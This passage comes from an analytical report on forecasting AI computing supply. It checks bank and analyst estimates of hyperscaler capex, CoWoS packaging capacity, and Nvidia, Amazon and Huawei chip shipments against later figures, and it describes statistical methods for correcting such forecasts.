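computing power ratio = revenue ratio ÷ ratio of price per H100-equivalent

Both effects are probably present in 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026) lists rising memory and storage prices as a major reason for higher server costs in the first quarter, though an AI search tool generated the article's table. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.9% to between 71% and 72% in the fourth quarter, so costs would rise from about 25% of revenue to between 28% and 29%. More expensive memory could explain the drop, but so could the early production costs of Rubin, which is also a faster chip. Counts of racks shipped would help separate price from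 quantity.

Capex needs another adjustment, since hyperscalers also spend on things other than AI. Goldman Sachs estimates AI spending by subtracting each company's 2022 capex, because it thinks nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. Vanguard puts total 2022 capex at $159 billion. Subtracting that from the January and August forecasts for 2026 leaves $381 billion and $640 billion. The August figure for AI spending is therefore 1.68 times the January one, compared with 1.48 times for total capex. If AI equipment and buildings also cost 20% more than analysts assumed in January, hyperscalers would be buying 1.4 times as much as analysts expected.

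That quantity includes buildings as well as computing equipment. Alphabet said that about 35% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on data centres, and 65% on servers and networking equipment. A data centre can take years to fill, so an unexpected rise in capex this year may add computing power in 2027 or 2028.

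## Chip, rack and packaging estimates checked against later figures

Forecasts of chips, racks and packaging capacity are harder to check than revenue forecasts, because the later figure is often just another estimate, sometimes from the same bank. Bajarin warns in a review of old AI forecasts that a newer forecast shows only that expectations have changed. Amazon and Nvidia have disclosed a few chip totals, so some chip forecasts can be checked against company figures. For CoWoS capacity and finished racks, forecasts can only be compared with other estimates.

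### CoWoS capacity

In August 2023, an unnamed forecaster cited by Bajarin put the industry's CoWoS packaging capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month. The forecaster expected it to reach 20,000–25,000 by late 2024 and 25,000–30,000 in 2025, and thought packaging was unlikely to remain a serious bottleneck after 2024. In July 2026, TSMC said packaging was still tight enough to limit its customers' growth.

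The 2023 forecast started from about the right capacity. Epoch AI uses a range of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month for the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 for the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025. The last two ranges are about 1.7 and 2.5 times what the forecast predicted for those dates. The forecaster expected capacity to grow by roughly 30% a year, but it grew by more than 90%.

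Bajarin estimates that the 2023 forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of 2.7 to 3.2, but he compares it with another forecast, a January 2025 model that put capacity at more than 80,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. Compared with the middle of Epoch AI's benchmark range, that figure was at least 14% too high, and the 80,000 that MoneyDJ reported in October 2024 was 14% too high. If the 2023 forecaster meant average capacity during 2025 rather than the year-end level, the ratio falls to about 2.0, which still makes the 2023 forecast far too low.

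Forecasts for the end of 2026 have also risen. TrendForce's *TSMC Faces Order Cut Fears* (2025) cites a January 2025 report in the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, that TSMC would reach 90,000 wafers a month by then. According to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025), Morgan Stanley expected 100,000 until November 2025, when it raised its estimate to at least 120,000 to 130,000. Jensen Huang had visited Taiwan to secure supplies for Rubin, and TSMC had then decided to make 20,000 more logic wafers a month at 3 nanometres. Morgan Stanley reasoned that packaging capacity would have to grow to match. Its earlier estimate may have been a fair reading of TSMC's plans before they changed.

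In July 2026 the bank Mizuho raised its 2026 packaging forecast from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) links the change to fast-rising demand for server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips. If some of the extra packaging goes to CPUs, it will add fewer AI chips than the wafer count suggests.

Chen reported the same month that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. TSMC must therefore have already ordered most of the machines it will run in December 2026, so Mizuho had probably learned of existing orders rather than new ones. Long lead times also limit the error in a well-informed forecast for the coming months, since TSMC can't quickly add machines it hasn't ordered. They limit the error in a forecast for the end of 2027 much less. In July, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to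 divide up its orders, but TSMC had months left to place them.

The January 2025 forecast of 90,000 was 10% too low if the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2026 (90,000 to 110,000) is right, and 36% too low if Mizuho's figure is right. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so the size of the error may still be unclear after the end of the year.

### The rumoured order cuts of early 2025

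In January 2025, Taiwanese newspapers reported that TSMC's largest customers were cutting their orders for CoWoS-S, the older version of the CoWoS packaging process. One report, cited by TrendForce, said Nvidia might cut its CoWoS-S orders at TSMC and another supplier by as much as 80%. But the Commercial Times reported that total demand for CoWoS had not changed, because Nvidia was moving to the newer CoWoS-L. TSMC was also planning to equip a newly bought factory for CoWoS-L instead of CoWoS-S. An analyst who asked only about CoWoS-S would have heard accurate reports of a steep drop in orders and wrongly concluded that demand for AI chips was falling.

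Another rumour was that Nvidia had cut its total CoWoS orders for 2025 from over 400,000 wafers to 380,000. In March, the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo replied in *I conducted an industry survey on TSMC and Nvidia* (2025) that the orders were about 370,000 wafers and had hardly changed since late 2024. He thought some people had overestimated the orders to begin with, and others had mistaken Nvidia's faster switch from the B200 chip to the B300 for a cut.

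Kuo's figure was only 3% lower than the one people were treating as bad news. The argument was therefore mostly about whether Nvidia had changed its plans, and a compute forecaster could have used either figure.

Kuo also reported that TSMC was still aiming for about 70,000 wafers a month in December 2025, the middle of Epoch AI's later range. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the range comes from industry reports that could have relied on the same target.

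### Nvidia's racks in 2025

Forecasts of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks started far too high, and the earliest are hard to interpret. Longport's *Morgan Stanley*, from September 2024, gives the bank's estimate as 60,000 to 70,000 GB200 servers a year, worth $210 billion. Nvidia was then planning racks of both 36 and 72 chips, so 65,000 units could have meant between 2.3 million and 4.7 million chips. The $210 billion requires the top of both the volume and price ranges, 70,000 units at $3 million each. The bottom of both, 60,000 units at $2 million each, gives $120 billion.

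By January 2025, analysts had cut their forecasts for Nvidia's 2025 shipments of 72-chip Blackwell racks from 50,000–80,000 to 25,000–35,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025* (2025). The cut didn't apply to Blackwell chips in smaller servers with conventional x86 processors. Morgan Stanley then cut its forecast from 30,000–35,000 racks to 20,000–25,000, with fewer than 20,000 in its pessimistic case, according to a translated summary on SemiWiki (2025).

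Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Morgan Stanley put the year's rack shipments at 27,300, down from 28,000. That is 0.42 times the middle of the original range and 0.91 times the middle of the January range. It is 1.21 times the middle of Morgan Stanley's February range, so the bank had overcorrected, cutting its forecast by about 10,000 racks when a cut of about 5,000 would have been right.

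Part of Morgan Stanley's reasoning was also wrong. It expected growth in cloud companies' capex to slow, possibly to single digits by the end of 2025, and was worried by Microsoft's remarks about more efficient AI models. Hyperscalers' capex instead grew by 73% that year. The bank's view that networking and power were bottlenecks was better founded.

Other analysts mostly blamed supply too. Saleem's *Here Is What Wall Street Analysts Are Forecasting About NVIDIA’s GB200* collects banks' research notes from February 2025. Baird's analyst said that new design features had taken time to optimise and that data centres lacked power and space. KeyBanc's analyst blamed low manufacturing yields for the racks, and thought customers were postponing rack orders and buying B200 chips in ordinary servers instead. HSBC lowered its rack forecast for Nvidia's fiscal year ending January 2026 from 35,000 to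 30,000, and expected more B200 sales to offset the delay.

A delay cuts a new product's first-year output sharply because production rises steeply after launch. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 racks in the launch month and 1,000 more each month after that. If it starts in March, it makes 55,000 racks by the end of December. If it starts in May, it makes 36,000, or 35% fewer. A delay reduces an established product's output much less. If a factory is already making 5,000 racks a month and plans to make 6,000 from July, postponing the increase by two months lowers its annual output by 3%, from 66,000 to 64,000.

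Morgan Stanley's monthly figures show a similarly steep rise. The bank estimated that manufacturers made about 5,500 racks in November 2025, 29% more than in October and about a fifth of its total for the year.

However, 27,300 is only an estimate, and a remark by Nvidia suggests it may be too low. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia said that by April 2025 hyperscalers were deploying almost 1,000 of these racks a week. At that pace, they would have deployed about 35,000 from May to December. By that count, the forecasts of 50,000 to 80,000 were still too high, but Morgan Stanley's February forecast was too low by an even wider margin.

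The number of racks is also a poor guide to the number of chips. If Morgan Stanley's figures are right, manufacturers completed at most 21,800 racks from January to October, which would hold 1.57 million Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had shipped 3 million Blackwells by October. Some of those shipped in late 2024 and others went into smaller servers, but Epoch AI thinks the 72-chip rack was by far the most popular format. Many chips were probably waiting in unfinished racks. KeyBanc believed that Nvidia counted chips as sold when they reached the server assemblers, which would be consistent with this.

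HSBC's estimates for Blackwell's early revenue were too low, unlike the original rack forecasts, which were too high. Days before Nvidia reported its results for the quarter ending in January 2025, the bank expected about $5 billion of Blackwell revenue for that quarter and about $10 billion for the next. Nvidia reported $11 billion, followed by roughly $24 billion.

### Rubin and the racks of 2026

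Nomura's latest revision looks like a smaller version of the 2025 delay. In November 2026 the bank cut its forecast for Rubin chips in 2026 by 19%, from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). It blamed poor yields of HBM4, a new generation of memory, scarce packaging, and the difficulty of cooling denser racks. But it lowered its 2026 forecast for all of Nvidia's 72-chip racks by only 3%, from 62,000 to 60,000, and raised its 2027 forecast from 66,000 to 75,000, so the two-year total rose by about 5%.

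杨 (2026), in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, says Nomura's 19% cut to its Rubin shipment target reflects delayed shipments rather than lower demand. Nvidia had already announced that Rubin racks were in production and that some partners were running them.

The 3% cut in racks understates the loss of computing power in 2026, because Blackwells replace some of the missing Rubins. If every Rubin goes into a 72-chip rack, Blackwells fill the remaining racks, and a Rubin is twice as powerful as a Blackwell, Nomura's revision would reduce the racks' total computing power by about 8%.

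In December 2025 Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast from 60,000–70,000 racks to 70,000–80,000. Nomura's figure of 60,000 is 20% below the middle of the new range. The two banks may be counting different things, though, because Nomura's figure averages 5,000 racks a month, which is less than Morgan Stanley's estimate for November 2025.

### Amazon's Trainium2

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. The next month Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", which is 56% of the estimate. The estimate was of chips that already existed, so later events cannot explain the error.

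Epoch AI had worked from Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* (2025) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Rainier had 500,000 Trainium2 chips and was planned to reach 1 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI used satellite images and company statements to estimate that there were 714,000 chips at a site in Indiana and 320,000 at one in Mississippi, about 1.03 million in all.

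Getting from Rainier to all of Amazon requires two more assumptions:

total = Rainier chips ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

Epoch AI's later account of the method gives ranges of 70% to 85% for Rainier's share and 60% to 90% for Anthropic's. The midpoints give about 1.8 million chips, and the extremes give 1.35 million and 2.46 million. Amazon's figure therefore fits only if nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips were at Rainier. The count of chips at the two sites may have been quite accurate, and most of the error could have come from estimating how many were elsewhere.

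Morgan Stanley's February 2025 forecast of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year was much more accurate. Epoch AI assigns about 300,000 of Amazon's 1.4 million to 2024, which leaves 1.1 million for 2025, a forecast-to-estimate ratio of 1.0. The match is less exact than it looks because the 2024 share comes from a SemiAnalysis chart of relative production, TSMC packages chips weeks before Amazon receives them, and Epoch AI has also reported the bank's forecast as a range of 1.1 to 1.4 million.

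Morgan Stanley also predicted about 180,000 Trainium3 chips for 2025. Amazon made the chip generally available only in December, and Jassy expected "fuller volumes" in early 2026. TSMC could still have packaged 180,000 by the end of the year, but customers were probably using far fewer.

Estimates of Amazon's older chips vary even more. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024, counting all types. SemiAnalysis's chart implies about 500,000, of which 300,000 were Trainium2s and 200,000 were older chips.

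### Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips

The best check on Epoch AI's method of dividing revenue by price is Huang's October 2025 disclosure that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so the ratios of disclosure to estimate are 0.93 and 1.18. The two errors nearly cancel in the total, which is 6.84 million estimated and 7 million disclosed, a ratio of 1.02.

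The error in computing power is larger because Epoch AI undercounted the more powerful chip. If each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, the estimate comes to 10.7 million H100-equivalents and the disclosure to 11.6 million, which is 1.08 times the estimate.

Epoch AI had already raised its Hopper prices slightly, partly because its count was too far above Nvidia's, so this was not a blind test. Rounding could explain the remaining Hopper gap but probably not the Blackwell one, since the estimated 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million dies and Huang claimed 6 million. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, assumed too high a price for Blackwell, or missed sales of cheaper Blackwell versions.

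News reports of the disclosure could have led a forecaster to a much larger error. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) gives 6 million Blackwells without explaining that Huang was counting dies, and misprints the number of Hoppers as 4 billion. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) compares 4 million Hoppers with the 20 million units Nvidia expected to ship of its newer chips. Those units are dies, and 20 million dies make 10 million chips, so the increase is 2.5-fold rather than fivefold.

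### Huawei's chips in 2025

Huawei has not published its 2025 output of Ascend AI chips, and outside estimates differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, Bernstein 700,000 and SemiAnalysis 805,000. Bloomberg reported about 300,000, but only for the newer 910C.

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, and this difference in definition would explain part of the factor of four. A count of what China can make on its own is useful for judging export controls, but it leaves out chips that Huawei could build from imported parts, such as the TSMC processor dies and foreign memory it had used.

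Differing definitions don't fully explain the gaps between estimates. For the 910C alone, Bloomberg's estimate is about 300,000, Bernstein's is 350,000 and SemiAnalysis's is 653,000. There was a similar gap for the 910B in 2024, when the Financial Times reported 200,000 and three other sources gave 400,000 to 450,000.

### The estimates side by side

The ratios below use the midpoint of each range. "Estimate" means the later figure describes a past period but is not a company disclosure. "Forecast" means the later figure is itself a forecast.

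| Quantity | Forecaster and date | Estimate | Later figure | Later figure ÷ estimate | Type of later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2024 | Unnamed, August 2023 | 20,000–25,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 1.67 | Estimate |
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2025 | Unnamed, August 2023 | 25,000–30,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 2.55 | Estimate |
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2025 | Unnamed, January 2025 | Over 80,000 | 65,000–75,000 | Under 0.88 | Estimate |
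| CoWoS wafers a month, December 2025 | Kuo, March 2025 | 70,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.00 | Estimate |
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2026 | Commercial Times, January 2025 | 90,000 | 140,000 (Mizuho) | 1.56 | Forecast |
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2026 | Morgan Stanley, before November 2025 | 100,000 | 120,000–130,000 | 1.25 | Forecast |
| Nvidia racks, 2025 | Unnamed, before January 2025 | 50,000–80,000 | 27,300 | 0.42 | Estimate |
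| Nvidia racks, 2025 | Unnamed, January 2025 | 25,000–35,000 | 27,300 | 0.91 | Estimate |
| Nvidia racks, 2025 | Morgan Stanley, February 2025 | 20,000–25,000 | 27,300 | 1.21 | Estimate |
| Nvidia racks, 2026 | Morgan Stanley, December 2025 | 70,000–80,000 | 60,000 (Nomura) | 0.80 | Forecast |
| Rubin chips, 2026 | Nomura, before November 2026 | 2.02m | 1.63m | 0.81 | Forecast |
| Trainium2, total to end of 2025 | Epoch AI, January 2026 | 2.5m | 1.4m | 0.56 | Company disclosure |
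| Trainium2, 2025 only | Morgan Stanley, February 2025 | 1.1m | About 1.1m | 1.0 | Company disclosure minus estimated 2024 chips |
| Hopper, total to October 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 4.3m | 4m | 0.93 | Company disclosure |
| Blackwell, total to October 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 2.54m | 3m | 1.18 | Company disclosure |
| Huawei Ascend, 2025 | US Commerce Department, 2025 | 200,000 | 805,000 (SemiAnalysis) | 4.0 | Rival estimate with a different scope |

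Only four of the sixteen rows use a company disclosure, and three of those check Epoch AI's estimates of chips that designers had already shipped. Morgan Stanley's Trainium2 forecast is the only bank forecast in the table checked against a company figure.

### Were distant capacity forecasts too low?

The CoWoS forecasts made furthest ahead were too low by the largest factors. The August 2023 forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 for 16 months ahead and 2.5 for 28 months ahead, as one would expect when an error in the growth rate compounds. Forecasts made about a year or less before the end of 2025 were either close or somewhat too high.

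But the two largest errors come from a single forecast, which Bajarin chose as the clearest example of analysts being too cautious. The only other forecast made more than 18 months ahead is the January 2025 one for the end of 2026, and its error is still uncertain. Both were made during the same boom, and even two independent forecasts would both be too low a quarter of the time if errors were equally likely in either direction. A forecast made just before a slump could be far too high, as chip sales forecasts were in late 2000.

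### Were first-year forecasts too high?

The evidence on new products is more mixed. The original forecasts for Blackwell racks were more than twice the later estimate, and Nomura has cut its forecast for Rubin's first year. Intel also seems to have sold far fewer Gaudi3 chips than it forecast, probably because, unlike the racks, they lacked buyers. According to Epoch AI, Intel forecast in late 2024 that it would sell 200,000 to 250,000 in 2025. Intel disclosed $361 million of write-offs on Gaudi inventory in mid-2025 and has apparently not published Gaudi sales figures since.

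Other new products arrived faster than analysts expected. Blackwell's revenue in its first full quarter was more than double HSBC's estimate, despite the rack problems. Baird expected Nvidia's GB300 to overtake the GB200 only in the second half of 2026, but the B300, the chip in the GB300, made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue by the quarter ending in October 2025. AMD's MI350 chip also launched ahead of schedule, soon after demand for its MI325X had disappointed.

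The B300 was an upgrade to an existing chip and went into racks much like those its customers were already installing. The GB200 rack and Rubin each depended on several difficult new parts at once, and a shortage of any one of them can stop a rack from shipping. This suggests a narrower pattern, that forecasters are too optimistic about the first year of a complex new system. The evidence comes from two Nvidia products, though, and Rubin's first year isn't over.

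### Were errors in the mix larger than errors in the total?

Errors in the mix of chip generations were usually larger than errors in the total. The estimate of Nvidia's total was off by 2%, but the estimates of Hopper and Blackwell counts were off by 7.5% and 15%. Nomura cut its estimate of Rubin racks by 19% and its estimate of all racks by 3%. Epoch AI's January 2026 revision also raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPUs by far more than their estimated number, mainly because it assumed a faster switch to newer chips.

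Some of this is just arithmetic. The percentage error in a total is a weighted average of the errors in its parts:

error in total = sum of (each part's share of the outcome × its percentage error)

For Nvidia, the weighted average error is 57% × 7.5% − 43% × 15%, or about −2%. A weighted average cannot be larger than the largest error among the parts, and it is much smaller when the errors have opposite signs. Errors tend to have opposite signs when the total is fixed. Nvidia reports its revenue, for example, so assigning too much of it to Hopper leaves too little for Blackwell.

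The August 2023 packaging forecast and Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate had no firm figure to constrain their totals, and both totals were badly wrong. Accurate totals therefore depend on having a firm figure to divide, such as reported revenue.

Errors in the estimated chip mix also matter less when they involve less powerful chips. Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's older chips for 2024 ranges from 200,000 to 1 million. Each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power, so moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises Amazon's total computing power by only about 16%.

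## How to correct a bank estimate before using it

A forecaster can correct a bank's estimate by multiplying it by a factor that reflects how similar forecasts turned out. Researchers who have tested such corrections have usually found small gains, and sometimes losses, so the adjustment should be modest. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Record what the estimate measures, the period it covers, its date and its original source.
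2. Collect past ratios of outcome to forecast for the same kind of quantity at the same horizon.
3. Average the logarithms of those ratios and shrink the average towards zero.
4. Take the interval from past errors, not from the spread among banks.
5. Add a downturn as a separate scenario.
6. Combine the result with evidence of a different origin, such as company disclosures, power connections or satellite images.
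7. Remove price changes before converting money into computing power.

### Recording what a forecast covers

Forecasts of capital spending in 2027 run from about $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, but much of that range comes from counting different companies. Moody's expects the five largest US hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend over $1 trillion, up from $800 billion in 2026 (金融界, *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元*, 2026). Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion from the five hyperscalers alone, compared with a consensus of $1.1 trillion (الاقتصادية, *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027*, 2026). TrendForce's total of over $1.5 trillion covers nine companies, four of them Chinese. S&P Global Ratings uses another group, which includes SpaceX but not CoreWeave (Gibson, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, 2026).

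Comparing growth rates removes most of the difference in scope. Moody's figures imply growth of at least 25% in 2027 and TrendForce's imply about 60%, so the two firms still disagree. Moody's gives only a lower limit, so treating it as exactly $1 trillion lowers the forecast.

The date of the forecast matters just as much. The five hyperscalers' 2026 spending looks likely to be 1.52 times the December 2025 consensus, but only 1.06 times the June 2026 consensus. So a correction that suits a forecast made just before the year begins is much too large for one made halfway through it.

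The forecaster should also check whether someone has already corrected the figure. Goldman Sachs's $1.2 trillion is above the consensus, so multiplying it by a factor estimated from past consensus forecasts would correct it twice.

### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

The standard statistical correction fits a straight line through past forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast + error

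If forecasts need no correction, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If *b* is less than 1, the highest forecasts tend to be too high relative to the others, and the fitted equation lowers them. The forecaster corrects a new forecast by putting it into this equation.

Fitting a line works badly with few observations. In the earlier example of a chip designer, the consensus was 5.0, 8.0 and 9.0 million chips in three successive years, and the company shipped 7.0, 7.5 and 9.6 million. The fitted line is 4.1 + 0.54 × forecast, which lowers a fourth-year consensus of 10 million to 9.5 million. Adding the average miss of 0.7 million instead raises it to 10.7 million, and multiplying by the geometric mean of the ratios of shipments to consensus raises it to 11.2 million. Because the methods disagree on the direction of the correction, three years of data are too few to show whether the forecast should go up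 or down.

Even corrections estimated from longer records can make forecasts worse. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) tested corrections to professional forecasts of the US economy, estimating them at each date using only the data a forecaster would have had by then. Adding the average past error made forecasts worse for 11 of 12 economic variables, including growth, unemployment and inflation. For one measure of inflation, it raised the squared error by 42%. The straight-line regression made forecasts worse for 9 of the 12 variables.

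Interest rates were the exception. Adding the average past error to each forecast reduced the squared error for all eight interest rates and bond yields that Eva and Winkler tested, by 6% to 40%. Rates had fallen for decades, and forecasters had kept underestimating the fall. Analysts have made a similar error with hyperscaler capex by repeatedly expecting growth to return to normal. But Eva and Winkler required at least 20 years of quarterly forecasts, and the capex boom has provided only three annual ones.

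Eva and Winkler also show how a correction can fail at a turning point. One rule was based on the assumption that forecasters revise too little, so it moved each forecast further in the direction of its latest revision. When the pandemic began, forecasters cut their economic growth forecasts, and the rule lowered them further. The economy then recovered faster than even the original forecasts had implied. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, which examines US inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021, likewise finds that error patterns change over time.

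### Corrections by machine learning

van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, predicted US companies' earnings from analysts' forecasts, past earnings, share prices, 67 financial ratios and economic data. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases into groups with similar features and predicts the average outcome of the group. The difference between an analyst's forecast and the random forest's gives an estimate of the analyst's bias before the company reports.

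Between 1986 and 2019, analysts' two-year earnings forecasts were too high by an average of $0.38 a share, when earnings averaged $1.39. A random forest model's average error was less than a cent, with overestimates and underestimates offsetting each other. But its squared error was only 6% lower than the analysts', so its typical miss was only about 3% smaller. Its squared error was 2% lower for one-year forecasts and 6% to 8% lower for forecasts one to three quarters ahead.

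The gain was small partly because bias made up little of the analysts' error. Mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. At two years, the average error was $0.38, which squares to about 0.15, and the mean squared error was 2.01, so bias accounted for only 7% of the total. Subtracting $0.38 from every two-year forecast would have removed that 7%, slightly more than the random forest did, but nobody knew the right amount in advance.

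Even the published gains may be overstated. *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa, 2025) found that the 2023 study had look-ahead bias because it used information that was not yet available at the time of the forecast. Without this bias, trading on the predictions was not profitable, and simple linear models forecast earnings just as accurately.

*Expectations Matter*, by Campbell, Ham and colleagues, found that 80% of the machine-learning models it tested failed to beat analysts. According to Terry College of Business' *Can AI beat your analyst?*, the study tested 3,024 models, and the successful ones corrected an analyst's forecast instead of predicting earnings from scratch. The gains were largest for small companies with few analysts and modest for large ones.

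Compute forecasters are mostly interested in very large companies, and they have far fewer past forecasts to work with than the roughly one million that van Binsbergen and colleagues used at each horizon. They therefore have only enough data to support a simple correction to the bank's figure.

### Choosing a reference class

The past forecasts or companies used for a correction form its reference class, and the choice of class can reverse the direction of the adjustment. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, start from a method that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. The forecaster finds similar cases, looks at how they turned out, makes a prediction for the case at hand, judges how predictable such cases are, and moves the prediction towards the average of the class:

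corrected forecast = class average + *r* × (original forecast − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. If similar companies grew by 10% on average, a bank forecasts 40% growth and *r* is 0.5, the corrected forecast is 25%.

Kahneman and Tversky did not explain how to choose the similar cases, so Theising and colleagues tested different ways of choosing them on 21,808 US companies from 1950 to 2019. For each company, they found past companies that were close to it on a single measure, such as size or profit margin, and used those companies' later sales growth to forecast a range of outcomes. They then checked whether actual growth fell into each part of the range as often as forecast.

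The best measure for grouping companies was the change in their operating margin over previous years, followed by the margin itself. Grouping companies by industry, which is common practice, gave the worst results for growth over one, three and five years. The best classes drew on 30 years of history. For one-year growth, the best class missed the correct percentiles by 0.17 percentage points on average.

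In one of Theising and colleagues' two examples, 15 analysts expected 3M's sales to change by between −2.4% and +3.3% in a year. These forecasts were slightly below the middle of 3M's reference class, but outcomes in the class varied much more than the forecasts did, so an investor who relied on the analysts' range would have been overconfident. In the other example, 43 analysts forecast that Amazon's sales would grow by between 14% and 23%, and only about 12% of similar companies had exceeded the highest forecast. That is a reason to ask for a good explanation of the forecast, though it could still be right. Theising and colleagues tested the reference-class ranges but left correcting analysts' forecasts for later work, so they don't show that moving Amazon's forecast towards the average would have improved it.

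Adjusting hyperscaler capex forecasts towards a reference class of ordinary companies would have made them less accurate in 2025. The consensus at the start of that year was for capex growth of 20%, which was already far too low, and moving it towards typical corporate growth would have lowered it further. A reference class of recent capex forecasts would suggest raising the estimate instead, but it covers only one boom.

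For forecasts one year ahead, the track record of capex forecasts deserves more weight because it measures the error the forecaster wants to correct. It is of little use for 2030, because no forecast from this boom is four years old yet. The fact that most fast-growing companies have eventually slowed down is better evidence for that year.

### How far to shrink the average

Logarithms make errors in either direction comparable. The log ratio is +0.69 if an outcome is twice the forecast and −0.69 if it is half. These average to zero, whereas the plain ratios, 2 and 0.5, average to 1.25.

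The forecaster then multiplies the average log ratio by a shrinkage factor, *k*, between 0 and 1:

*k* = *t*² ÷ (*t*² + *s*² ÷ *m*)

Here *t* is the typical size of a lasting bias in forecasts of this kind, *s* is the typical size of the temporary error in one observation, and *m* is the effective number of independent observations. If *t* and *s* are both 0.2 and the record contains three independent years, *k* is 0.75. But three years from one boom provide little more information than one independent year, just as ten banks provide little more than one. With *m* at 1, *k* falls to 0.5, and the forecaster keeps half the average.

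The value of *t* is a matter of judgement. Someone who thinks lasting biases are typically only 0.1 would get a *k* of 0.2 and keep a fifth of the average. Keeping half is a reasonable compromise for capex, but no study has estimated the right fraction.

*Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) proves that a rational forecaster who shrinks estimates by the best amount will still fail the standard tests for bias. So if a shrunk forecast turns out too low again, that alone is not a reason to stop shrinking.

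### A $1 trillion forecast

Suppose that in December 2026 a bank forecasts capex of $1 trillion for 2027. To correct this estimate, a forecaster uses the ratios of outcome to consensus for the three previous years, which are 1.25 for 2024, 1.42 for 2025 and 1.52 for 2026. The 2024 ratio takes growth as 50% when analysts expected 20%, and the 2025 ratio rounds growth to 70%. The 2026 ratio is still partly a forecast, because it compares the December 2025 consensus with an estimate from late August 2026.

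The log ratios are 0.22, 0.35 and 0.42, and they average 0.33. Halving the average gives 0.165, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.18. If the boom continues, the corrected forecast is $1.18 trillion.

The forecaster also allows a 15% chance of a downturn in which spending is 0.7 times the bank's forecast, or $700 billion. That would be about an eighth less than Moody's estimate for 2026. The expected multiplier is:

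0.85 × 1.18 + 0.15 × 0.7 ≈ 1.11

The expected figure is about $1.11 trillion. A simulation should draw from the two scenarios separately, because the average doesn't show the possibility of a fall.

The 15% is also a judgement. Chip sales fell in two of the nine years from 2017 to 2025, which would justify a higher number. Evidence from Moody's, reported by 金融界, supports both a higher and a lower one. The five hyperscalers have $2.8 trillion of spending commitments beyond their adjusted debt, including $1 trillion of data-centre leases that have not started, which make a sudden stop less likely. But they and CoreWeave are spending $800 billion in 2026, compared with $644 billion of cash flow after dividends in the year to June, which leaves them vulnerable if lenders become nervous.

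To get a 90% interval, the forecaster measures how far the three past log ratios were from the shrunk average of 0.165. The gaps are about 0.06, 0.19 and 0.26, with a root mean square of 0.185. Using that as the standard deviation gives an interval from $870 billion to $1.6 trillion if the boom continues. Including the downturn, with the same spread, lowers the bottom of the interval to about $650 billion. Three errors are too few to measure a spread well, so the true interval is probably wider still. The gap between Goldman Sachs's 2027 forecast and the consensus is much smaller, at 9%.

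Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Value used | Alternatives | Expected multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the average log ratio kept | 50% | 25% to 75% | 1.03 to 1.19 |
| Chance of a downturn | 15% | 5% to 30% | 1.16 to 1.04 |
| Outcome ÷ forecast in a downturn | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.85 | 1.08 to 1.13 |
| Past ratios | 1.25, 1.42, 1.52 | 2024 and 2025 only | 1.09 |
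| Past ratios | 1.25, 1.42, 1.52 | 1.30, 1.44, 1.38, from Vanguard's totals | 1.10 |

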